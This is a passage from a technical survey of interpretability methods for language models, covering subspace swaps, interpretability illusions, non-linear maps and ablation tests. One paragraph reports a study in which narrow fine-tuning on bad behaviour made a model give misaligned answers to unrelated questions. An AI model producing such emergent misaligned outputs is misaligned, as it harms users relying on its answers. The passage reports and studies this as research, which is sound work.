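The learned subspace can be very large. Dalton (2026), in *How Post-Training Influences Verbalized Algorithmic Computation in Language Models*, used boundless DAS to look for the carry in Olmo-3-7B-Instruct while the model wrote out four-digit additions step by step. For example, no carry enters the tens column in 1324 + 2413 = 3737. Changing that carry to 1 should change only the tens digit, giving 3747. Dalton trained on 1,024 input pairs and used another 256 to choose the layer, position and training run. The table shows the results on 64 new pairs for two checkpoints. The earlier checkpoint had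 learned only from example answers, and the final one had also gone through preference training and reinforcement learning.

| | Earlier checkpoint | Final checkpoint |
|---|---|---|
| Dimensions swapped, out of 4,096 | 2,137 | 2,102 |
| Exactly the predicted answer | 1.6% | 12.5% |
| All other digits unchanged | 62.5% | 90.3% |

In the earlier checkpoint, one of 64 swaps gave the predicted answer, while 24 changed a digit that the carry shouldn't affect. We would expect this from copying half of the activation space. Even a random subspace of this size contains, on average, about half of the squared length of any difference between two activations, so the swap copies much besides the carry. Calling these 2,100 dimensions "the carry subspace" would be misleading even if the accuracy had been high.

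But size doesn't fully explain the failure, because Dalton also copied entire activations at eight tokens in layer 27 and never got the full predicted answer. The linear signal was fairly weak, since probes identified the incoming carry 71% to 74% of the time at the end of the prompt, compared with 57% for always guessing the more common value. The model had also written out part of its working by then, so it could have recovered the carry from that text at later tokens. Dalton notes that the carry could also be spread over many tokens and layers, and that the model may not use the carry algorithm at all.

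Some variables need only one direction. *Causal Interventions Reveal Typologically Organized Syntactic Mechanisms in Multilingual Language Models* (Boguraev, Nakai and colleagues, 2026) swapped a single coordinate between sentences such as "The man near the cabinet is" and "The men near the cabinet are". In four models with 1 to 3.4 billion parameters, directions learned in one language also shifted the verb toward singular or plural in other languages. They had a clearly smaller effect on other grammatical constructions and on sentences with random, ungrammatical continuations. One coordinate suits a variable with two values, but a variable for an agent who could be any of 80 people probably needs more. Plotting the cause and isolation scores against k could help a researcher find the right number.

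### When several algorithms fit

High accuracy for one algorithm doesn't rule out another. Trinley and colleagues tested three explanations for how models choose pronouns. In one of their texts, the first sentence refers to a technician as "they", the second refers to a customer as "she", and the third has a blank where a pronoun for the technician belongs. A model should choose "they" if it links each person to a pronoun, "she" if it repeats the latest pronoun, and "he" if it relies on stereotypes.

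In Gemma-2-9B, boundless DAS found subspaces for all three algorithms, with accuracies of 1.00, 1.00 and 0.90 at the best layers. The algorithms sometimes predict the same pronoun, so a subspace can score well for one algorithm while encoding another. The researchers therefore built three datasets, each with source sentences that make one algorithm predict a different pronoun from the other two, and tested each learned rotation on every dataset.

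The rotation for the latest pronoun stood out from the other two, scoring 0.99 on one dataset in Gemma-2-9B while they scored 0.26 and 0.14. The rotations for linking and for stereotypes tended to succeed and fail on the same datasets, with scores of 0.80 and 0.82 on one of them in OLMo-2-13B. Trinley and colleagues conclude that these two share a subspace. An agent subspace also needs to be tested against rival variables, such as "first noun" or "most recently mentioned person".

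### Roles and fillers

McCoy, Soulos and colleagues (2026) make similar edits without training on any swaps. In *The Emergent Symbolic Structure of Artificial Neural Networks*, they start with a formula for how a model might represent a whole sentence and fit it to the model's activations.

The formula has to distinguish "The doctor treated the lawyer" from "The lawyer treated the doctor", which adding up one vector per word can't do. It therefore pairs each word, called a filler, with a role such as subject or object. The tensor product of two vectors multiplies every number in one by every number in the other, which gives a matrix. Let doctor = (1, 2), lawyer = (3, 1), subject = (1, 0) and object = (0, 1). Adding the matrices for doctor-as-subject and lawyer-as-object gives a matrix with (1, 2) in its first column and (3, 1) in its second. Reversing the roles swaps the columns. A further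 linear map turns the matrix into a vector as long as the activation:

activation ≈ W × (sum of filler ⊗ role) + b

McCoy and colleagues learned the filler vectors, the role vectors, W and b by fitting the formula's output as closely as possible to the real activations. They then replaced the model's activations with the formula's output. In GPT-OSS-20b, they did this at every layer for the variable part of the input, in six tasks that included arithmetic, syllogisms, Python code and turning active sentences into passives. With roles designed for each task, accuracy stayed within 2.4 percentage points of the unmodified model's. In the best formulas, each token's activation also represented all of the tokens before it.

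The formula makes it possible to edit one part of a sentence by subtracting one filler-role pair and adding another:

new h = h − (polite as object adjective) + (polite as subject adjective)

For "The economists stopped the polite tourists", the model should then respond as if the sentence were "The polite economists stopped the tourists". In a task that asked for the sentence in the present tense, moving an adjective succeeded 98.0% of the time. Success rates were 95.8% for relative clauses and 89.2% for prepositional phrases. The average over 31 types of edit in all six tasks was 90.3%.

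These results are in one respect more persuasive than the same accuracy from DAS would be, because DAS trains its subspace to make the swaps succeed, whereas McCoy and colleagues trained the formula only to reproduce activations. The formula also often worked for word-role combinations left out of its training, which it couldn't do if the model stored every combination separately.

However, the edits change every activation that should differ according to the formula, across layers and tokens, so they don't locate a variable in a small part of the model. If the formula is accurate, the edited activations closely resemble those for the new sentence, and the model should respond as it would to that sentence. When the researchers edited only the word's own token, changing the word still worked almost as well, but changing its role worked much less well. So GPT-OSS seems to store a word's identity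 mostly at that word's token and spread information about its role over many tokens.

The roles are also grammatical, and the sentences in the GPT-OSS language tasks all had the basic order subject, verb, object. The subject of "helped" is also the agent in such sentences, so the edits can't separate the two roles. McCoy and colleagues included passives in a separate analysis of seven models, but examined only the activation of the full stop. A word's position in the sentence fitted those activations better than its grammatical role did. Moving the agent between an active and a passive sentence would show whether any of these representations track the agent.

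### A country that the prompt never names

Swaps can also test whether a model uses an intermediate step that the prompt leaves out. In *Latent Concept Disentanglement in Transformer-Based Language Models*, Hong, Vasudeva and colleagues (2026) gave models prompts like "Sydney, Canberra. Nantes, Paris. Oshawa," where the correct continuation is "Ottawa". A model could reach that answer in two hops, from Oshawa to Canada and from Canada to its capital, although the prompt never mentions Canada.

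Suppose the source prompt pairs universities with telephone calling codes, and its last university is in Switzerland. The base prompt pairs cities with capitals. If part of the model holds only the country, copying its value from the source run into the base run should make the model output Bern, not 41, which is Switzerland's calling code and the source prompt's answer. This test is much stricter than checking whether the patch makes the model output the source prompt's answer.

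In Gemma-2-27B, with 20 examples in the prompt, two attention heads in layer 24 came closest to passing. The 2025 preprint of the same work reports that copying their output put the predicted capital in the model's top ten at least 73% of the time, and in first place more than 40% of the time. Before the swap, its rank was typically in the hundreds or thousands. The heads' outputs were also similar for prompts with the same country, whatever the prompts asked for.

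This is good evidence that the model works out the country on its way to the answer. But the swap succeeded only just over 40% of the time, so the model may also reach the answer in other ways. The researchers also copied the heads' entire outputs, so they didn't find a subspace within them. When the prompt contained only two examples, these heads had little influence on the answer, even though their outputs already distinguished countries to some extent.

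Hong and colleagues also studied variables with numerical values. They trained small two-layer Transformers on tasks such as adding a hidden number. In the prompt "5, 9. 3, 7. 1, 5. 2,", the second number in each pair is 4 more than the first, so the answer is 6. For each hidden number, they averaged the output of the second attention layer over 200 prompts. These averages lay in numerical order almost exactly on a line, with over 99.9% of their variance along one direction.

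Replacing a value with a blend of two others tests whether the line works as a scale. For hidden numbers from 1 to 10, a point a third of the way along the line should make the model add 4. The model usually gave the predicted answer, which was almost always among its top three. In a similar task about points on a circle, the averages for different radii lay close to a plane, and blending two of them gave a radius near the intended value.

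Averaging over prompts removes most of the variation from their other numbers, so the 99.9% doesn't mean the layer's output encodes nothing else. Each model also learned only one task, so the experiment doesn't test whether a hidden number stays separate from everything else in a text, as it must in a language model.

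## When a successful swap does not show the model's own mechanism

Interchange intervention accuracy measures how often a swap changes the model's answer in the way an algorithm predicts. Even a perfect score does not show how the swap produced the answer. The swap may have replaced a variable that the model uses, or it may have activated a pathway to the answer that the model never uses on unedited inputs.

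### A swap through an inactive path

Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, demonstrate the problem with a network small enough to check by hand. It takes a number x and computes three hidden values and an output:

hidden state = (x, 0, x)

output = 2h₂ + h₃

The output always equals x and comes from h₃. The value h₁ has no effect on the output. The value h₂ is 0 for every input, although any other value would change the output.

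Suppose the base input is 1 and the source input is 5, so the hidden states are (1, 0, 1) and (5, 0, 5).

| Direction swapped | Edited hidden state | Output |
|---|---|---|
| h₁ | (5, 0, 1) | 1 |
| h₂ | (1, 0, 1) | 1 |
| h₃ | (1, 0, 5) | 5 |
| (1, 1, 0)/√2 | (3, 2, 1) | 5 |

In the last row, the two states have coordinates 1/√2 and 5/√2 along the direction. The swap therefore adds 4/√2 times the direction, or (2, 2, 0), and the output becomes 2 × 2 + 1 = 5. This works for any pair of inputs, so the direction has an interchange intervention accuracy of 100%, although the network never uses h₁ or h₂ to compute its output.

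Neither h₁ nor h₂ can do this alone, because h₁ differs between the inputs but has no effect, while h₂ has an effect but doesn't differ. Swapping along their sum uses the difference in h₁ to change h₂. Makelov and colleagues call this an interpretability illusion. To check for it, a researcher can split a direction into the part that affects later layers and the part that doesn't, then swap each separately. If swapping only the first part loses most of the effect, the original swap may be working through an inactive path.

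### Name position in GPT-2

Makelov and colleagues found the same pattern in GPT-2 small. Their sentences introduce two people, such as Mary and John, and then repeat one name, as in "John gave a bottle of milk to". The model should continue with the other name, "Mary". Kevin Wang and colleagues had earlier found that, in this task, heads in layers 7 and 8 encode whether the repeated name came first or second. Heads in layers 9 to 11 then use this information to pick the other name. The feed-forward part of layer 8 lies between these two groups of heads, but it contributed little.

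Makelov and colleagues used distributed alignment search (DAS) to learn one direction for name position in the space of that feed-forward layer's 3,072 hidden values, and another in the residual stream just after the layer. The layer's output matrix converts the 3,072 values into 768, so changes along at least 2,304 dimensions do not affect its output. Every part of the residual stream can affect some later component, so there they treated a direction as read if it affected the queries of three important later heads.

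The table shows how much each swap reduced the model's preference for the correct name, followed by the share of answers it flipped. A reduction of 100% removes the preference on average, and a larger reduction reverses it.

| What they swapped | Feed-forward layer | Residual stream |
|---|---|---|
| Whole activation | −8% / 0.0% | 123.6% / 54.8% |
| Learned direction | 46.7% / 4.2% | 140.7% / 74.8% |
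| Only the part that is read | 13.5% / 0.2% | 127.5% / 63.1% |
| Only the part that is ignored | 0% / 0.0% | 13.9% / 0.4% |

In the feed-forward layer, most of the effect depends on the ignored part, and swapping the whole activation slightly strengthens the right answer. In the residual stream, the effect remains without the ignored part.

The feed-forward result came from test sentences with new names, objects, places and templates, so overfitting doesn't explain it. Testing on new templates can't detect this kind of illusion, although it can reveal when a direction fits only its training sentences. Makelov and colleagues even found a direction with a stronger effect after replacing the layer's weights with random numbers.

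They expect such directions in most feed-forward layers between a component that writes a variable and one that reads it. The residual stream carries the variable past the layer, so the layer's hidden values also vary with it, including in directions that the output matrix ignores. Other directions in the layer can write to the part of the residual stream that later heads read, and DAS can find such a direction by combining one of each kind.

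The same thing can happen with facts. In GPT-2 XL, swapping one direction could make the model continue "The Eiffel Tower is in" with "Rome", but the effect vanished without the ignored part. ROME is a method that changes a fact by making a small edit to one feed-forward layer's weights. Peter Hase and colleagues found that it works even in layers that don't seem to store the fact, and this dependence on the ignored part may explain why. Makelov and colleagues show that in layers 20 to 35, a ROME edit closely resembles an intervention along one direction, and that this intervention also fails without its ignored part. A successful edit is therefore poor evidence of where the model stores a fact.

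### The reply by Wu and colleagues

In *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024) reject the word "illusion" and regard these directions as facts about how a network arranges its activations. Their main argument is that the proposed check also rejects h₃, the direction the small network really uses.

The output depends on the hidden state only along (0, 2, 1). The direction h₃ = (0, 0, 1) therefore splits into a part that affects the output, (0, 0.4, 0.2), and a part that does not, (0, −0.4, 0.8). Wu and colleagues calculate that swapping along the first part changes the output from 1 to 1.8, only a fifth of the full change from 1 to 5.

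This figure depends on leaving the shortened direction at its reduced length. Rescaling it to length 1, as in an ordinary swap, changes the hidden state to (1, 1.6, 1.8) and the output to 5. (Wu and colleagues expected rescaling to weaken the effect further.) But with or without rescaling, the check can't distinguish h₃ from the misleading direction (1, 1, 0)/√2 in this network. The read part of the misleading direction also points along (0, 2, 1), so the misleading direction passes too after rescaling. Without rescaling, it keeps 40% of its effect, more than the 20% that h₃ keeps.

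The check is more informative in GPT-2, where the output matrix uses 768 directions instead of one. Even there, losing some of the effect doesn't prove an illusion. Wu and colleagues point out that there is no reason to expect a network's variables to stay out of directions that don't affect the next layer.

They also object that the feed-forward direction flipped only 4.2% of answers, which they interpret as a failure to find the variable. They note that a large percentage reduction in preference can be trivial, since a drop in probability from 0.505 to 0.5025 counts as a reduction of about 50%. But GPT-2's preference was much stronger. It favoured the right name by about 33 to 1 on average, and a 46.7% reduction leaves roughly 6 to 1. Makelov and colleagues argue that this is a substantial effect for one component, since several components usually contribute to the same signal.

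The objection to the experiment on facts is harder to answer, because Makelov and colleagues trained and tested each direction on a single pair of facts. Each direction might only return the source's answer for that pair.

The two groups agree on much in practice. Wu and colleagues reproduced the main contrast, finding an accuracy of about 70% in the residual stream and 4% in the feed-forward layer. Makelov and colleagues recommend searching in the residual stream, because everything earlier layers contribute at a token position passes through it.

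They still disagree about what the feed-forward result means. The layer could contain two subspaces that both carry name position and cancel each other out, which would explain why swapping the whole activation has so little effect. Makelov and colleagues can't rule this out for any particular layer, but they doubt that it happens in every layer where such a direction exists. The existence of such directions in layers with random weights supports their doubt, because those layers haven't learned to carry name position. Even if the direction reveals something real about the geometry of the activations, its existence isn't evidence that the model has learned to use it.

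### Maps flexible enough to fit any algorithm

DAS rotates the activation before it swaps coordinates. A more flexible method can use any invertible function φ, swap some of the resulting coordinates, and convert the result back into an activation:

new h = φ⁻¹(swapped coordinates from the source, remaining coordinates from the base)

Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, prove that if φ can be any such function, every algorithm for a task fits every network that meets five conditions:

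1. The possible inputs can be listed, as all finite texts can.
2. Different inputs always produce different activations, in every layer.
3. In every layer, each possible answer has some activation that produces it.
4. The network has enough layers and neurons to match the algorithm's steps in order, with at least one neuron to spare in each layer.
5. The network solves the task.

The proof works because an activation identifies its input completely. Suppose a researcher swaps the agent from "The nurse called the pilot" into "The doctor treated the lawyer". φ can be chosen so that the coordinates after the swap identify both the new agent and the whole base sentence. If no real input has this combination of coordinates, φ⁻¹ can map it to any activation that makes the model answer "nurse". The swap then succeeds because of φ, but the researcher attributes the success to the model.

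*How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (Geiger, Harding and Icard, 2025) connects this result to an older philosophical argument that almost any physical system runs any program if we can freely choose how to map its states to the program's. Many philosophers assumed that requiring the right causes and counterfactuals would block the argument. The theorem shows that these requirements are not enough if the map is unrestricted.

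Sutter and colleagues also trained such functions on real networks. In one task, a small network received two pairs of vectors and had to judge whether the vectors matched in both pairs or in neither. With rotations, accuracy for the natural algorithm fell sharply in the third layer, which suggested that the intermediate results were no longer easy to change there. With a flexible function, accuracy was nearly perfect in every layer, so it no longer indicated where those results were located. On an untrained network, the most flexible function still exceeded 80% accuracy, compared with about 50% for guessing.

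They repeated the test on the name task with Pythia models of 31 million to 410 million parameters. The two smallest models never learned the task, but a flexible function fitted the algorithm almost perfectly to untrained models of every size. This result goes beyond the theorem, which assumes that the network solves the task. In the largest model, the function fitted the algorithm almost perfectly at every stage of training, although the model began to learn the task only around step 3,000.

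Swaps therefore need an untrained model as a baseline as much as probes do, especially swaps that use the non-linear versions of DAS that did best at changing a city's attributes.

Testing on new items can also reveal the problem. When Sutter and colleagues trained the flexible function on one set of names and tested it on another, its accuracy was low. The theorem guarantees only that a suitable function exists, not that training will find one or that it will work on new inputs.

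### Whether linear maps are safe

One answer to the dilemma is to allow only linear maps, assuming that models store variables along directions or in linear subspaces. Sutter and colleagues consider this reasonable when a researcher has independent grounds for the assumption. Their results offer some support. Over the course of training, accuracy with a linear map roughly followed Pythia-410M's ability to do the name task, while accuracy with the most flexible function stayed near 100%.

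But they can't turn this into a formal reason to prefer linear maps, and a linear map sometimes scored higher than the model itself. The assumption also doesn't hold for everything. Other researchers have found days of the week arranged in a circle and numbers along a helix.

In November 2026, Sutter, Yao and colleagues (2026), in *Parasite Features*, showed that linear maps can also produce misleading successes. Suppose a model stores a subject's gender as −1 for "man" and 1 for "woman", and the number of the coming verb as −1 for singular and 1 for plural. "The man next to the counter" gives (−1, −1), and "The woman next to the counter" gives (1, −1). A researcher tests the absurd rule that women take plural verbs, using this invertible linear map:

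first coordinate = gender + 0.5 × number

second coordinate = gender

The man's coordinates are (−1.5, −1) and the woman's are (0.5, 1). Replacing the man's first coordinate with the woman's gives (0.5, −1), which converts back to a gender of −1 and a number of 3, so the model now favours a plural verb. The swap seems to confirm the rule, although the model never uses gender to choose the verb.

A rotation has less freedom. In this example, it can raise the number from −1 to at most 0, the boundary between singular and plural. It could raise the number further if the genders were farther apart. Sutter, Yao and colleagues prove that rotations can also produce such false features, under stricter conditions.

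They tested the absurd rule on Pythia-1B with a rotation followed by a linear map of just two coordinates. Swapping one of those coordinates had strong effects in many layers. They also applied the method to carrying in two-digit addition in Llama-3.1-8B. Rotations alone had failed there, but swaps with this method changed the tens digit as the carry algorithm predicts.

To test whether the model uses the two-dimensional plane they had found, the researchers moved activations to many points in it and recorded the outputs. One diagonal separated sums with a carry from sums without one, but the answer changed along the other diagonal. The absurd rule gave the same pattern. For real subject-verb agreement, the direction that separated the inputs also changed the output. Removing the plane for carrying lowered the model's accuracy on addition only from 99.1% to 98.8%. This is strong evidence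 that the model doesn't depend on the plane, though later layers can sometimes compensate for missing information.

The same method could also connect the carry to adding amounts other than 10, so testing a deliberately wrong algorithm is another useful control. If it fits as well as the proposed one, the connection probably comes from the map rather than the model. These results don't rule out a carry variable in Llama, since the model could store one in a non-linear form.

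All these experiments took place in the residual stream, so searching there doesn't guarantee a faithful result. Searching there does avoid the problem in GPT-2's feed-forward layer, where the misleading direction relied on values that the output matrix ignores. But a flexible map can still connect two directions that the model uses for different purposes.

### Activations that no input produces

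Most swaps combine parts of two activations, and the result may not resemble any activation the model produces on its own. Suppose a model's activations fill a disc of radius 1. If the source is (1, 0) and the base is (0, 1), replacing the base's first coordinate with the source's gives (1, 1), which is outside the disc, 1.41 from its centre. *Addressing Divergent Representations from Causal Interventions on Neural Networks* (Grant, Han and colleagues, 2025) proves that this eventually happens for nearly every shape a set of activations can have. The exception is a box whose sides line up with the coordinates being swapped.

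Grant and colleagues also measured how far edited activations were from natural ones in language models, for three methods including a version of DAS. They used the earth mover's distance, which is roughly the average distance that one set of points would have to move to match another. Edited activations were farther from natural ones than natural activations were from each other. They stress that this alone doesn't invalidate the methods.

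An unusual activation is harmless if it differs from normal ones only in directions that don't affect later layers. It can also be harmless if a later layer responds only to the sign of a value, so that 3 and 30 have the same effect. It is harmful if it triggers a path that the model normally doesn't use. The model may then produce the predicted answer through that path instead of its usual mechanism, or its behaviour may change in ways that the test doesn't measure.

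Distance from the natural hidden states can mislead, as in the network of Makelov and colleagues, where every natural state has the form (t, 0, t). The faithful swap, which replaces h₃, gives (1, 0, 5), which is 2.83 from the nearest natural state, while the misleading swap gives (3, 2, 1), which is 2.45 away. The faithful swap is harmless despite the greater distance because its output is the same as for the natural state (5, 0, 5), which differs only in h₁. The misleading swap sets h₂ to 2, a value that no input produces and that affects the output. Researchers should therefore measure the distance separately in the directions that later layers read.

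Grant and colleagues propose training the map with an added penalty, the counterfactual latent loss, which pulls each edited activation toward natural ones. If a swap should produce the agent "nurse" and the patient "lawyer", a suitable target would be the model's own activation for "The nurse treated the lawyer". In a 7-billion-parameter model, the penalty brought edited activations closer to natural ones without reducing the accuracy of the swaps. A second version, which applies only to the directions thought to carry the variables, improved accuracy on unfamiliar inputs in artificial tasks.

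Grant and colleagues present this as a first step. An edited activation can be close to natural ones and still be wrong for its input. In the example about gender, a smaller edit could set the number to 1, its normal value for a plural subject. The combination might then look ordinary, even though the model never derives a plural verb from the word "woman".

### Finding the inputs on which an explanation holds

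An average accuracy can also hide groups of inputs within which swaps nearly always work, as in the earlier example of "(A and B) or C". Li and colleagues find such groups in four steps:

1. Keep only the inputs that the model answers correctly.
2. Use DAS or another method to find a location that might hold the variable.
3. Link two inputs if swapping in both directions gives the predicted answers, then search for a large group in which at least 98% of pairs are linked.
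4. Train a classifier to predict from an input's features whether it belongs to the group, and test it on new inputs.

In the example, the two groups differ in whether "A and B" is true. This suggests that the location with an accuracy of 0.78 held only C, not the final answer. Since "A and B" is true for a quarter of the inputs, swaps should then have these results:

| "A and B" in the base | "A and B" in the source | Share of swaps | Swaps that succeed |
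|---|---|---|---|
| false | false | 9/16 | all |
| true | true | 1/16 | all |
| false | true | 3/16 | half |
| true | false | 3/16 | half |

The expected accuracy is 10/16 + 3/16 = 0.81, close to the observed 0.78, so a location that reliably holds a different variable would produce about this many failures.

Li and colleagues used this result to improve the algorithm. They added "A and B" as a separate variable and searched for it with DAS. The search found one location where swaps worked almost perfectly and an earlier one where they worked only partly. Grouping the inputs by their results at the earlier location suggested that A was the next missing variable. Repeating this method recovered the whole structure of the calculation.

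However, high accuracy within a group isn't always meaningful. A swap that does nothing still counts as a success whenever the base and source have the same answer. In this task the answer is "true" for 5/8 of the inputs, so even a location with no effect would yield a perfect group containing all of those inputs. One of the two groups that Li and colleagues found has this weakness. "A and B" is true for every input in that group, which makes the final answer true as well, so swaps within it should leave the answer unchanged. The other group contains both answers, so its high accuracy is real evidence.

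The classifiers could predict which group new inputs belonged to, so the division isn't an accident of the sample. But the new inputs came from the same artificial task. For an agent subspace that works on active sentences and often fails on passives, a researcher would also need to test new active and passive templates. Testing "It was the lawyer who was treated by the doctor" would show whether the division depends on the passive itself or on a particular word order.

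## Removing or keeping a subspace to test necessity and sufficiency

A successful swap shows that a subspace can change the answer, but the model might give the same answers without that subspace. Ablation tests whether the subspace is necessary by removing what it carries. Retention removes everything else to test whether the subspace is sufficient. Neither test needs a proposed algorithm or a second input.

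### Replacing variation with an average

Let μ be the average activation over some reference text, and let the columns of U be perpendicular directions of length 1 that span the subspace. Kean and Boix-Adsera use these formulas, in which I is the identity matrix:

ablation: new h = μ + (I − UUᵀ)(h − μ)

retention: new h = μ + UUᵀ(h − μ)

Suppose h = (2, 1, 3), μ = (−1, 2, 1), and the subspace is the single direction u = (0.6, 0.8, 0). The difference h − μ is (3, −1, 2), and its part along u is (0.6, 0.8, 0). Ablation subtracts this part from h, which gives (1.4, 0.2, 3). Retention adds it to μ, which gives (−0.4, 2.8, 1). Along u, the ablated activation has the average value of 1, and the retained activation has h's original value of 2.

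Setting the value along u to zero would be simpler, but it can damage the model even when the value carries no information about the input. If the value is close to 50 on every input, it doesn't distinguish between inputs, but later layers may still depend on it. Changing it to 0 could then break the model, while changing it to its average would have almost no effect.

Retention changes the activation much more than ablation does when the subspace is small. Keeping 2 of 4,096 dimensions sets the other 4,094 to their averages, so if the model then fails, the unusual activation may be the cause.

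### When other components compensate

Ablation has the opposite weakness. If the model carries the same information in two places, removing one copy may change nothing, and a researcher may wrongly conclude that the model doesn't use it.

*The Hydra Effect* (2023) reported that when researchers disabled one attention layer during factual recall, the effect of another attention layer increased and partly made up for the loss. *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models* (Rushing and Nanda, 2024) found such compensation in several model families. It was usually incomplete, but it varied so much between prompts that it sometimes more than made up for the loss.

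Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, argue that much of the apparent compensation after an ablation comes from weakening opposition rather than a backup switching on. They studied true-or-false judgements in four models with 7 to 9 billion parameters. In each model, one or two neurons accounted for 53% to 57% of the total effect on the verdict. Some later neurons pushed against the verdict, and this opposition shrank steadily as the researchers weakened the main neurons' signal. Of the 81 later directions they tested, 52 behaved this way and 16 reinforced the signal.

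For example, suppose the main neuron adds 4 to the score for the right answer and a later neuron subtracts a quarter of that, leaving 3. Removing the main neuron also removes the subtraction, so the score falls from 3 to 0. The main neuron then seems to contribute 3 instead of 4. The later neuron seems to help because its contribution rises from −1 to 0, although it still subtracts a quarter of whatever the main neuron adds. Ahmad and colleagues chose their directions for their links to words about truth and falsity, so the proportions may differ elsewhere.

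### Erasing a property

Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2020), in *Amnesic Probing*, used ablation to test which grammatical properties BERT uses to predict words. They trained a linear classifier to read a property from the last layer, removed the directions it used, and repeated this until no new classifier did better than guessing the most common label. Since removing any directions may harm BERT's predictions, they also removed the same number of random directions. BERT's activations have 768 dimensions, and it predicted words with 94% accuracy before any removal.

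| Property | Directions removed | Accuracy after removal | Accuracy after random removal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grammatical relation | 738 | 7.1% | 12.3% |
| Detailed part of speech | 585 | 12.3% | 56.5% |
| Broad part of speech | 264 | 61.9% | 89.7% |
| Start of a phrase | 36 | 94.2% | 93.8% |

Removing grammatical relations lowered performance mostly because it removed nearly the whole activation. Without the random baseline, grammatical relations would look like the most important property. A probe identified the start of a phrase with 85% accuracy, compared with 59% for guessing, but removing that information did not harm performance.

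Later methods remove less. *LEACE* (2023) gives a formula for the smallest change that prevents linear classifiers from predicting a property better than a constant guess. *Improving Causal Interventions in Amnesic Probing with Mean Projection or LEACE* (2025) compared it with the repeated classifiers. In two of three cases, removing random directions did more harm than removing the directions the classifiers found. This did not happen with LEACE or with a simpler method based on class averages. But *Erasing the Wrong Thing* (2026) points out that even a perfect linear erasure may leave information that a non-linear network can recover.

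*Interventional Probing in High Dimensions* (Rozanova, Valentino and colleagues, 2023) applied the classifier method to natural language inference. In its examples, two features determine whether one sentence entails another: how the meanings of two swapped nouns are related, and whether the context preserves or reverses that relation. Removing both features from a RoBERTa model left its accuracy at about 80%. Removing the entailment label itself lowered that model's accuracy by only 1.6 percentage points, but lowered another RoBERTa model's accuracy by 16.5 points.

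The researchers suspect that the activations hold several copies of the information. They also treat the model's final classifier as linear, but a linear classifier that still scored 78% would itself be a linear probe that can read the label. RoBERTa's final classifier has a hidden layer, so it may use information that linear probes miss.

Rozanova and colleagues then kept only the directions they had found with the classifiers. Accuracy rose quickly as they restored directions for the label or for the two features combined. However, three random directions were sometimes enough to match the original accuracy, so retention tests need many random sets of directions as a baseline.

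### Damage to one task but not another

For a very small subspace, an equal-rank random baseline is easy to beat, because removing 2 random dimensions out of 4,096 should change almost nothing.

Removing a subspace can have a larger effect than removing a random one of equal rank even if the subspace isn't specific to one behaviour. Nadaf (2026), in *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace*, trained a model on narrow examples of bad behaviour, which made 27.7% of its answers to unrelated questions harmful or otherwise misaligned. Removing a small "persona" subspace throughout training reduced this to 0%, while removing a random subspace of equal rank made no difference. But removing the persona subspace also eliminated the narrow behaviour that the training was meant to teach.

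Testing other tasks is therefore essential. If ablating subspace A lowers accuracy on logic but not on arithmetic, logic may just be more fragile, so that any damage would affect it first. But if ablating subspace B lowers accuracy on arithmetic and not on logic, fragility can't explain both results. This pattern is a double dissociation.

*Modular Cognitive Architecture Emerges in Large Language Models* (2026) reports different effects from removing different groups of neurons in six models. Removing neurons selective for language caused grammatical errors but largely preserved the reasoning. Removing neurons selective for physical reasoning led to wrong conclusions in well-formed sentences. The study groups arithmetic, logic and code together as formal reasoning, so this comparison doesn't separate logic from arithmetic.

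In *One mechanism for many mental spaces*, Steele, Wen and Han (2026) swap subspaces to draw a finer distinction, between reporting a value and inferring from it. Their texts give an object's colour and a rule that assigns objects to people by colour. They trained one subspace to control the colour the model reports and another to control the person it infers. The two subspaces had separable effects, so the model can infer the person from one colour while reporting another.

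A comparison task must also leave room for accuracy to fall. Huang (2026), in *When Do Attention-Head Ablations Support Causal Claims?*, tested GPT-2 small on addition problems that it never got right. Accuracy could not fall any further, so Huang measured the probability of the right answer instead. Removing five heads selected on a word-copying task harmed copying far more than removing random heads did. But the evidence that removing the selected heads harmed copying more than arithmetic was weak at first (p = 0.078) and weaker in a larger run (p = 0.274).

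### A subspace of one or two dimensions for logic

Kean and Boix-Adsera looked for what they call a minimal viable subspace, the lowest-rank subspace that preserves performance on a task when they remove everything outside it. Their task is to judge conditional arguments, which take four basic forms. With the rule "If the cube is little, then it is yellow", they are:

| Form | Second premise | Conclusion | Valid? |
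|---|---|---|---|
| Modus ponens | The cube is little. | The cube is yellow. | yes |
| Denying the antecedent | The cube is not little. | The cube is not yellow. | no |
| Affirming the consequent | The cube is yellow. | The cube is little. | no |
| Modus tollens | The cube is not yellow. | The cube is not little. | yes |

Each form also has a version whose rule ends in a negation, such as "then it is not yellow", so there are eight forms in total. The researchers combined these with 14 families of templates, 48 sets of content and two vocabularies, one of ordinary words and one of nonsense words. After they removed 32 items in which a noun and a verb shared a stem, 10,720 remained, half of them valid.

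This design avoids a weakness of the six-operation dataset, in which each operation always has the same label. Here, a model has to combine two facts to tell whether an argument is valid: which half of the rule the second premise concerns, and whether the premise affirms or denies that half.

The prompt asks for "1" if the argument is valid and "2" if it isn't. The researchers fitted each subspace as follows:

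1. Run the intact model and record its probabilities for the next token.
2. Run it again with retention at every token position in one layer.
3. Measure how far the new probabilities q differ from the original probabilities p.
4. Adjust the directions in U to reduce the difference, without changing the model's weights.

The measure is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence:

KL = sum over tokens of p × log(p / q)

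If the intact model gives "1" a probability of 0.99 and "2" a probability of 0.01, but the restricted model gives each 0.5, the divergence is 0.64. The divergence is 0 if the probabilities match exactly. The fitting rewards a subspace only for reproducing the intact model's output and never uses the correct answers.

Kean and Boix-Adsera did this at 15 depths in Qwen3-8B and Gemma-4-12B, with both models answering directly. The rank needed to preserve performance generally fell with depth. A failed search does not prove that a rank is too low. From layer 6 of Qwen onward, one coordinate accounts for 99.98% of the variance, and the search stalled in several layers. At layer 6, requiring the subspace to include two such coordinates reduced the divergence from about 0.67 to 0.0034 without raising the rank.

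The main results come from a rank-2 subspace at layer 22 of Qwen's 36 layers and a rank-1 subspace at layer 21 of Gemma's 48. On new items from familiar templates, ablation lowered accuracy from 0.99 to 0.51, averaged over the two models, while retention left it at 0.99. On unfamiliar templates and nonsense words, ablation lowered accuracy from 0.97 to about 0.50, while retention lowered it only to 0.96.

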